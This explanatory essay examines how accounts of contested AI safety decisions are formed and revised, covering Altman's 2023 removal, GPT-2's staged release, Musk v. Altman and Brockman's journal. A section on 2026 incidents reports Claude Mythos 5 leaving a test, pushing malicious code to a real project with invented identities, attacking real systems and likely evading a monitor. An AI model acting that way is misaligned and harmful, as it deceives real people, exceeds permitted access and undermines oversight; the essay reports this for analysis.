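# How histories of contested AI safety decisions are written and revised

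## Which AI safety decisions are contested, and who tells their history

Companies that train the most capable AI models have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, who may use it, and who inside the company makes the final decision. People argue about some of these decisions for years. In the best-known case, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. The announcement by OpenAI (2023) was a few paragraphs long and gave the reason in one sentence, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the directors in their duties. It gave no example. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back five days after his removal.

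There is now a great deal of evidence about those days. The journalist Karen Hao drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people for her book on OpenAI, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. In the spring of 2026, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, put several of the participants under oath. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors, testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, suggested "jealousy" or miscommunication instead, according to California Insider. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and, according to Michigan Public (2026), sidestepped the questions at the heart of his case. People still disagree about why the board acted, partly because they are often arguing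 about different things.

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) told investors that its mission came before their returns. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict.

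On the day of the dismissal, Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, left the board. The four remaining directors were Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat, as Altman had told the US Senate that May in testimony OpenAI published.

The arrangement changed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has since controlled a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and initially held 26% of it, while Microsoft held roughly 27%. Returns are no longer capped. "Controlled by a nonprofit" therefore fairly describes OpenAI in both 2023 and 2026, although the two arrangements are quite different.

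### Seven contested decisions

A *safety decision* is a choice, defended or attacked on grounds of safety, to release, delay, restrict, test or govern an AI system, or to change who decides. The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023 counts, even though its announcement did not give safety as a reason, because the removal changed who ran the company and people on both sides have argued about it as a matter of safety ever since. A decision is *contested* if informed people still disagree about what happened, why, or whether it was right.

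Seven decisions by frontier AI companies, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability of the time, meet both definitions:

- February to November 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but published only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in steps, and the full model in November.
- December 2020: Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned along with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals, early the next year.
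- 2022: Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude, in the spring by Anthropic's own dating, and kept it for safety research. The public got Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared.
- Late 2022: Microsoft tested a chatbot on users of its Bing search engine in India. Reporters later identified the model as GPT-4 and wrote that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of the two companies that was meant to review powerful models before release.
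- November 2023: OpenAI's board removed Altman, who returned within days under a largely new board.
- 2023, changed in February 2026: Anthropic published a scaling policy, a set of rules under which it would not release models above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. Under the new wording, which Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* takes from Axios, the promise to hold back dangerous models lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
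- April 2026: Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with new guardrails, as Goldman (2026) reported.

### Accounts and what they rest on

An *account* is a narrative of a decision that covers what happened, who did it and why. Its writer has two main kinds of material. A *contemporaneous record* is a document made at the time, such as an email, a chat message, a diary entry or minutes. *Testimony* is what a person says about the events afterwards, in an interview, in a book or under oath.

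Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, has left both a text message from the days of Sam Altman's dismissal and later testimony. Fortune (2026) reports that when Altman texted her to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad", she answered "Sam this is very bad". In a recording played in court in 2026, she accused him of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her five-word text shows how the situation looked to her that day but not why. Her testimony explains much more, but she gave it more than two years later, in answer to lawyers' questions.

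A *revision* is a change to an accepted account. New evidence can prompt one. In early 2023 the press understood the Indian test as an early trial of Bing's chatbot, but later reports, drawing on insiders and internal documents, described it as a test of GPT-4 that had bypassed a safety board. An account can also change because people read the same evidence differently. In February 2019 OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications*, which called its handling of GPT-2 an "experiment", admitted doubts about it and promised to discuss it again in six months. The term "staged release" first appears in an update OpenAI added to that page in May, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also dates the announcement of stages to May. By November OpenAI was writing of "our original staged release plan". "Original" may well refer to May, but someone who reads only the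 November post will probably assume that OpenAI had planned the whole sequence from the start.

A new interest can also prompt a retelling. When Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, the magazine 中国企业家杂志 took the facts of Altman's dismissal from Hao's book and retold them as a lesson for business owners in how far a company depends on its leader.

### Disputes over what happened, why, and whether it was right

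The dispute over the Indian test is about what happened. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker*, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to that investigation, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded anyway. Microsoft had given Semafor a different account in 2023, saying that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported on a complaint from the time, dated November 23, 2022, on Microsoft's own support forum about a misbehaving chatbot called "Sidney".

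This evidence conflicts less than it seems to. Microsoft's statement is about the start of testing and doesn't identify the model people were using two years later. The complaint shows that a chatbot was running by late November, but an ordinary user could not have known which model it used or who had approved it. The companies' records of the test could in principle settle both points.

The dispute over Amodei's 2020 departure from OpenAI is about why he left. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure warmly, mentioned a new project with less emphasis on products, and reported no disagreement. When Perrigo asked him about it four years later for *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, Amodei spoke of trust and shared values among his co-founders and declined to say whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal*, in a 2026 article that To Vima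 republished, accept that the founders left over safety but also point to years of quarrels about power and credit. By their account, Amodei would have stayed only if he reported directly to the board, and he said he could not work with Brockman.

The safety and power explanations may be compatible, since someone who believes that the wrong people are running a dangerous project has a safety reason for wanting power over it. He may also simply want the power, and either motive would lead to the same demand to report to the board. Historians can more easily learn from documents what Amodei asked for than how much each motive mattered to him.

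The main facts about GPT-2 were public from the first day, and people argued over whether OpenAI was right to withhold the full model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction a day later as largely negative, with many seeing nothing special in the model and no reason except publicity to withhold it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

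Even here the disputes overlap. The charge of publicity-seeking concerns OpenAI's motive, so proof that its staff sincerely feared misuse would answer it but would not settle whether the fear was reasonable. Altman's removal involves all three kinds of dispute, so a new document about one can leave the other two unresolved.

### Who tells the story, and what they want from it

Competing accounts of contested decisions now appear very quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (AP, 2026) reported that the company cited a "breach of trust" and that the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. The researchers published a letter, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement, both covered in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over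 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The newsletter writer thezvi then compared the accounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* and observed that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. By then OpenAI had mentioned a further breach without describing it, so outsiders were judging largely by reputation.

Companies have an interest in how their history is told because they want customers, investors, regulators and their own staff to trust them. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its chairman's *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presented the change as a simplification that made the nonprofit one of the best-resourced philanthropies ever. Hagey and Jin report that people inside Anthropic describe its brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Amodei helped that brand when he said on a podcast in February 2026 that withholding Claude had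 been "very commercially expensive" (quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). Microsoft told Semafor that lessons from its testing had shaped its approach to responsible AI. These accounts may be true, but the companies' interest in them is a reason to look for support from sources with less to gain.

Former staff are valuable witnesses because they were often present when decisions were made. But they also want vindication, and some now run competitors. Murati, who has since founded an AI company, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not worked to bring Altman back. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of her remarks, also includes Toner's less flattering testimony that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that she was the one who would decide it.

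Litigants need a story that supports their legal claims. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk cast himself in court as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control the company and profit from it. Musk also owned a competing AI company.

Reporters look for unpublished information and depend on sources who have their own reasons for talking. Their publications can also have financial ties to the companies they cover. Perrigo's article in *TIME* discloses that Salesforce, whose chief executive co-owns the magazine, had invested in Anthropic. Book authors can follow a company for many years, and they need a theme to unify a long narrative. Hao, who first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019, chose the company's growth into an empire as her theme.

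Campaigners write about past decisions to influence future ones. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, quoted the company's operating agreement to show that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which has long wanted more attention to the present harms of AI, described Anthropic's revised scaling policy as the end of a "veneer of safety". Forum and newsletter writers tend to be closer to the industry, and many want to know which companies deserve their trust or their labour. They can be as partisan as anyone. For example, thezvi titled a post on the 2025 restructuring *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

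Film-makers who tell this history need characters and a plot. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, a drama about OpenAI with Andrew Garfield as Altman, premiered in New York on October 5, 2026 and opens in American cinemas on December 25. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) calls it a cautionary tale and complains that Sutskever, its emotional centre, is reduced to "an abstract idea of personified idealism". For many viewers, the film will be the first account of Altman's dismissal they encounter, and coverage of the film already contains mistakes. Outlook India's *Artificial Buzz*, reporting on the premiere, put Musk on the board that removed Altman, but he had left it in February 2018, according to OpenAI's own 2019 announcement.

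## Internal documents and how they reach the public

Most of what people at a frontier AI company write about its decisions never leaves the company. The documents that do become public come mainly from lawsuits, leaks, regulatory filings and the company's own publications. Each time, somebody chooses which documents outsiders will see, and that person usually cares how outsiders read them. A historian has to find out how a document became public before relying on it.

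### Who chooses the papers

*Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. It can give an opponent a company's private papers, but lawyers on both sides influence which ones. One side's lawyers decide what to request, and the other side's lawyers search the files and hold back confidential legal advice. Most of the documents exchanged stay between the parties, and the public sees a page only if a lawyer attaches it to a court filing or shows it to the jury as an exhibit.

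The judge narrows the material further by ruling on what is admissible. Two days before the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Musk texted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about settling. Brockman proposed dropping the claims against individuals, and Musk threatened to make him and Sam Altman "the most hated men in America", according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. The exchange was inadmissible because courts generally exclude settlement talks so that people can negotiate freely. A historian can still use it, along with Brockman's private journal, which was admissible.

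Lawyers also have little reason to produce documents that don't bear on the legal claims. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could discuss on the stand, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, was outside the scope of the trial. The exhibits are therefore likely to be a much better source on money and control at OpenAI than on what its founders thought safety required.

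When a document is leaked, the public often doesn't know who chose to release it. In 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi described it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would also have overridden a good deal of state law. Readers cannot tell from a single leaked draft how it differed from earlier or later ones, or what the leaker hoped to achieve.

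Leaks can lead to further disclosures, though. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the bill in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered him at length. In thezvi's summary, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the bill better, which more or less confirms that the draft was genuine. Amodei also gave a new date for another contested decision, writing that Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February 2026, about two months before it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. He was defending the company's record and citing an example of restraint that had cost it money, so the date needs support from a document written at the time.

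Companies write their own regulatory filings, but the law specifies which subjects they must cover. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document that a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in an S-1, which makes it more trustworthy than a press release on matters such as ownership, revenue and legal disputes. The threat of lawsuits also makes companies cautious, so they list every risk they can think of and leave out arguments among executives. A company that stays private does not have to file an S-1.

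When a company publishes its own internal documents, it controls the selection. In March 2024, days after Musk first sued, OpenAI posted some of its early emails. Fortune (2024) quoted one from 2016 in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." The exchange is good evidence against his complaint that OpenAI had betrayed him by becoming closed-source. It has no bearing on his complaint that OpenAI had in effect become a subsidiary of Microsoft, and readers can't tell from it how many other emails on these subjects OpenAI decided not to post.

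Redaction, or blacking out parts of a text, is more transparent in this respect because readers can see that something is missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its models, includes a section on the scope of redaction. But that section appears in a list of recent changes to Anthropic's scaling policy, so the company also writes the rules on what it may black out.

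### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in a California state court on February 29, 2024, and sued again in federal court that August. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then, with Microsoft's help, turned the charity into a business that made them rich. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had ever made a binding agreement to keep it purely nonprofit, and that it could not have paid for its research if it had stayed that way. OpenAI also countersued, accusing Musk of trying to slow down a competitor.

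Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced public documents long before the trial. In April 2025, twelve former employees told the court in a brief that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Files that became public that November included a February 2023 message in which Altman asked Shivon Zilis, Musk's former liaison to OpenAI, whether he should praise Musk in public.

Brockman's journal mattered so much partly because of an early ruling. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let the claims of fraud and unjust enrichment go forward. To prove fraud, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant knew a statement was false or never meant to keep a promise. This made Brockman's private intentions in 2017 legally relevant, and his notes were the obvious place to look for them.

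OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial, and Gonzalez Rogers refused. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, reproduced the passage of her order on the journal, in which she wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". A judge deciding such a motion asks only whether a reasonable jury could side with the party opposing it, and has to read the evidence in that party's favour. Her statement was therefore not a finding against Brockman, though some later coverage treated it as one.

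Jury selection began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk testified for three days starting April 28, and Brockman took the stand on May 4. Other witnesses included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and several people gave evidence about Altman's dismissal in 2023. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims.

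Musk legally had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates for his three counts were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. Musk had testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI said that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner.

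Jurors can decide that a claim is late without deciding whether anyone did anything wrong. They only need to settle when any harm occurred and when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about it. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI kept its commitments to its donors. It also doesn't establish what Musk knew. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reported the finding that he "knew, or reasonably should have known" about the shift towards profit years before he sued, which could be true even if he hadn't noticed the shift.

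Both sides nonetheless described the result as settling more than it did. Musk called it a technicality and wrote that nobody following the case in detail could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The finding was about dates and supports neither statement. A verdict on the merits would have helped historians more, but its value would still have been limited, because jurors could reasonably have decided both that OpenAI's founders misled Musk and that they had made no enforceable promise.

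Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. That summer, International Business Times reported that his company xAI had appealed to the same court, but in a separate suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. In *Musk v. Altman*, it reported only his vow to appeal. Even if he appeals and wins, the appeal judges would probably decide only whether the lower court handled the time limits correctly, leaving the history to be examined at another trial.

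### Brockman's journal, question by question

Historians ask of any document whether it is authentic, when it was written, by whom, for whom and why, and what surrounded the quoted words. Brockman's journal is a good test because both sides printed parts of it. Musk's lawyers quoted short passages in a court filing. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published in response on January 16, set those passages inside longer extracts and added the company's commentary. In the journal, a "B-corp" is a public benefit corporation and a "C-corp" is an ordinary company.

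| Words quoted in Musk's filing | What his lawyers took them to show | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Musk on a call in September 2017: "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | Musk insisted that any new entity remain philanthropic | Musk was discussing how to turn the nonprofit into a B-corp or C-corp |
| Brockman, November 6, 2017: "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | Musk's co-founders secretly had other plans | Musk and his staff knew of this preference, and the two men were also open to a well-funded nonprofit |
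| Brockman, same date: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | Brockman worried about concealing the plans | He was explaining why they should not accept Musk's demand to "commit" to the nonprofit, and they never accepted it |
| Brockman, same date: "[Musk's] story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | Brockman admitted to dishonesty | It would have been deceptive to accept Musk's terms and create a for-profit later, so they did not accept |
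| Brockman, same date: "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from [Musk]" | Brockman knew that converting without Musk would be wrong | They considered removing Musk from the board and decided against it on moral grounds |

Nobody seems to doubt that the journal is authentic. OpenAI handed it over in discovery and later published parts of it, and Brockman answered questions about it under oath. But a genuine text can still change as people quote it. Brockman wrote that if OpenAI became a B-corp three months after claiming to be committed to the nonprofit, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers kept the "if". In her order, Gonzalez Rogers shortened the passage to say that Brockman could not claim to be committed because the claim would be "a lie". The Next Web went further and reported that he had called the nonprofit mission itself "a lie". He had not written that, and anyone who knew the journal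 only through that article would badly misjudge him.

OpenAI dates the disputed notes to November 6, 2017. By its account, talks with Musk about a for-profit company had collapsed in September because he wanted full control. In early October, Zilis passed on his demand that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit, which meant giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for a time. Musk left in February 2018, and OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, sixteen months after the notes rather than the feared "three months later". That gap weakens the idea that Brockman was already carrying out a settled plan in November 2017, although it doesn't rule out that he wanted one.

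The longest extract has a single date but seems to contain notes from both before and after a conversation with Musk. Near the start, Brockman is planning what to tell Musk. Further down, he records Musk's replies and writes that it was "definitely the best this meeting could have gone". The sentence about not being honest comes before the conversation and the one about stealing the nonprofit comes after it, but Musk's lawyers quoted them one after the other, as parts of a single worry.

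Brockman typed the notes, but many of the words in them are other people's. He set out some conversations with a first name or initials before each remark. Elsewhere he gave someone else's words without saying so. The complaint that wealthy donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion is Musk's, as Brockman remembered it, and OpenAI used coloured type to help readers tell the two men apart. The journal is a first-hand source for Brockman's own thoughts and a second-hand source for what Musk, Altman or Sutskever believed. It is still valuable evidence of their views because he wrote so soon after the conversations.

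Brockman wrote the journal for himself, and people find it convincing because he had no obvious reason to lie in it. But people also use private notes to try out ideas that they later drop, so an entry can show that a thought occurred to someone without showing that he acted on it. At trial, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Molo then pressed him on another entry from 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported. The entry proves that he thought about getting rich, but not how much that mattered to him compared with his other reasons for wanting a for-profit company.

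In part of the November text, Brockman was also working out what to say to Musk. Just after writing that he could not claim to be committed, he began a new line with "statement must be" and drafted a statement that the two men had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He may have honestly wanted to avoid making a promise he might break, or he may have been looking for words that were literally true but would keep Musk from learning what he really wanted.

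The context of Musk's remark on the September call clearly helps OpenAI. His phrase about a philanthropic endeavour comes from a sentence in which he asks how to "transition from non-profit" to some kind of corporation. He went on to say that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". The notes of the call make it hard to maintain that Musk opposed any for-profit company in 2017, but they don't establish whether he would have accepted the one that OpenAI built without him.

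The context of the November notes helps OpenAI less. The company's longer extract includes a line missing from the passages it reproduced from Musk's filing: "the true answer is that we want him out." It also restores the sentence before the one about honesty, in which Brockman could not imagine turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". That sentence supports OpenAI to some extent, because it suggests that Brockman was picturing a future quarrel and what Musk would say in it. But Brockman wrote that Musk's story would be *correct*, and that it would concern their "still wanting to do the for profit just without him", which he already wanted when he wrote the note. In its commentary, OpenAI insists that Musk knew of the preference for a B-corp, but it quotes no message telling him that they might want one without him.

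The line about stealing the nonprofit has a plausible innocent explanation. Brockman testified that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI", and *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, a TechCrunch report from the trial, connects the November entries with a plan he and Sutskever had discussed, but did not carry out, to remove Musk from the board. The same journal entry, in a part that OpenAI quoted in its commentary, records Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". On this reading, Brockman wrote the line as a reason not to do what it describes. Musk's supporters can still argue that Brockman had recognised what a conversion without Musk would amount to, and that OpenAI went ahead with one after Musk left.

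On both readings, Brockman in November 2017 preferred a for-profit company, wanted Musk out and was uneasy about what he could truthfully tell him. The readings differ on what he then said. Yuan (2026) reports in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman testified he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In her order, Gonzalez Rogers cited exhibits from late 2017 and early 2018 that she read as showing Altman committing to the nonprofit structure in conversation with Zilis, and added, "So did Brockman."

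If Brockman gave Zilis a firm assurance for Musk after writing that he could not, the journal is powerful evidence that Brockman knew he was misleading Musk. But if he said only that they would try to raise money for the nonprofit first, it is evidence of a scruple he acted on. A historian therefore has to look outside the journal, at the messages to Zilis and Musk. OpenAI's extract doesn't show what Brockman had just told Musk, because the text resumes after its single cut, marked "[...]", with Musk already replying.

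### Reports published soon after the event

The public waited more than eight years to read what Brockman wrote in November 2017, and then read it in excerpts that opposing lawyers had chosen. Some organisations publish their own accounts within weeks. Their writers can still consult complete computer logs and question everyone involved, but they write knowing that customers, politicians and the press will read the result.

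A test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that examines frontier models, led to several published reports. In July 2026 AISI gave models a hacking exercise in which they had to find protected data in a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, submitting malicious code to a real software project and inventing people to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's security team noticed the activity on July 28, and AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) on August 4. AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis on October 23.

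In August AISI had put much of the responsibility on itself. It had deliberately allowed open internet access, had not monitored the test as it ran, and had not told the model to avoid deceiving people. Some of the instructions were also faulty and made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI admitted that it had once judged that access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It said its mistakes could not explain everything, because the model had misbehaved even in some runs where the instructions were sound.

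Anthropic's first response focused on how the test was set up. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026), a CNN report, quotes a statement in which the company stressed the "deliberately permissive conditions", the removal of safeguards and the lack of specific restrictions on using the internet. All of this was true, and AISI had published the same facts.

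By October, AISI and Anthropic were each saying more about the part of the problem they had stressed less at first. AISI (2026) repeated that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves, but its new analysis was about how alignment failures, in which the model did not act as intended or respect its limits, had contributed to the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) still began with the open internet and the disabled safeguards, and noted that AISI no longer tests this way by default. The company then examined its own model's conduct. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these".

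The two accounts therefore agree that the set-up made the attack possible and that the model was also at fault. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they also agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared and that newer ones behaved this way far less, but that they do not agree on why. Historians usually give extra weight to an admission that hurts the person making it. Both organisations made one, even though AISI depends on its reputation for careful testing and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

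AISI counted ten runs in which a model took unsanctioned action, one of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported nine for Mythos 5. The figures match, but they describe the same AISI runs, so Anthropic's number is not independent confirmation. Anthropic also claimed that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, which protects its reputation. According to The Indian Express, however, the company acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

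The main danger of publishing fast is explaining an event before understanding it. Anthropic learned this from a different set of incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. On July 30, 2026 it described three of them as closer to operational failures, and wrote that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had replayed parts of the test with Mythos 5 and made it clearer that the targets were real. The model usually attacked anyway until the evidence became unmistakable. The company now thought the model had been reasoning its way towards a convenient conclusion. It wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" from Claude's own statements, and partly blamed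 its wish to disclose quickly.

Anthropic had already given Congress its first version of events, in a letter saying that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The letter is on Calvin's list of criticisms. Anthropic later walked it back, and Amodei counted it among the things that the company could have handled better. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had also missed an incident. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, the company came across some transcripts that the search had overlooked. Those led it to a fourth case, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

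Anthropic corrected its July account within about six weeks, whereas Musk and OpenAI were still arguing over Brockman's notes eight years after he wrote them. Anthropic still had the transcripts and could test explanations by rerunning the model from any point in them, but historians cannot rerun Brockman's decisions. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the worst incident, so other researchers can check the new explanation against it. For the rest of the material, outsiders depend on METR. Anthropic has given METR wide access for an initial eight weeks and allowed its own employees to share confidential information.

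## Interviews, memory and anonymous sources

Nobody transcribed most of the conversations that shaped OpenAI in its first eight years, so writers have to rely on people who were in the room or heard about them later. The books and magazine articles through which most readers know this history consist largely of these accounts, many of them given years after the event by people who refused to be named.

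### How the main narratives were made

*Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, came out in May 2025. Justin Hendrix, introducing her on his podcast, said it drew on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, as well as correspondence, documents and seven years of reporting. According to 中国企业家杂志, more than 90 of the 260 were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, so most had never worked there. Hao also wrote about communities near data centres, and residents of a Chilean suburb, for example, could tell her little about OpenAI's board. Judging by the totals, no more than 40 or so people gave her a second interview, in which she could have confronted them with what others had said.

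Hao was one of the first journalists to get inside OpenAI (Cadwalladr, 2026, *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*), but the company declined to cooperate with her book, *Empire of AI*, according to Wikipedia's article on it. Altman did speak to Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, who conducted more than 250 interviews for *The Optimist*, a biography of him published the same month as Hao's book. Sebastian Mallaby also had his main subject's cooperation for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), about Demis Hassabis and his AI laboratory DeepMind.

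A subject who cooperates can correct mistakes and explain his reasons, but he also gets many hours to make a good impression. If he refuses, the writer has to rely more on former colleagues, some of whom left angry. Neither is obviously better, so a reader would ideally compare a book of each kind. Comparing Hao's book with Hagey's is less useful than it looks because the two writers relied on similar sources, as Wikipedia also notes. Where their books agree, the same people may have talked to both of them.

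The *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz appeared in April 2026, ran to about 16,000 words and took them about a year and a half. It is usually described as based on "more than 100 interviews", but Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the number was well over a hundred and that he and Marantz had chosen to understate it. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the magazine's editor, David Remnick, said that they had talked to Altman six times, and Farrow corrected him, saying it was more than a dozen.

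Some of those conversations took place during *fact-checking*, when a magazine confirms what it plans to print with its sources and subjects. Book publishers generally leave this work to the author. Farrow told The Verge that he spent many hours on the phone with Altman near the end and dropped some material after hearing him out, including things that might have been true but would have been sensational. This was fair to Altman, but it means readers can't inspect the discussions that shaped the published evidence.

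Remnick disclosed that Condé Nast, which owns *The New Yorker*, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Farrow mentioned that he belongs to the class of authors who sued Anthropic for using their books. A historian would note these ties as readily as Elon Musk's ownership of a rival company, though neither discredits the article and they could bias it in different directions.

### What corrections can catch

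The best-documented error in these works concerns water use rather than the boardroom. WIRED (2025) reported that Hao had written that a data centre Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago, could use "more than one thousand times" as much water as the town's whole population. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025), by a reader who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged the figure. Hao and a Chilean collaborator went back to her source, a government document, and found that it gave the town's water use in litres when the numbers were in cubic metres, each equal to 1,000 litres.

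Hao (2025) published the calculation and the new text in December. Google's report allowed for up to 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year, and Cerrillos used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. This reduced the ratio of Google's potential water use to Cerrillos's actual use from more than 1,000 to 1.045. Hao took full responsibility for the error and thanked Masley. They still disagreed about the ratio, which he put at about 0.22, because she declined to discount the maximum that Google would have been permitted to draw.

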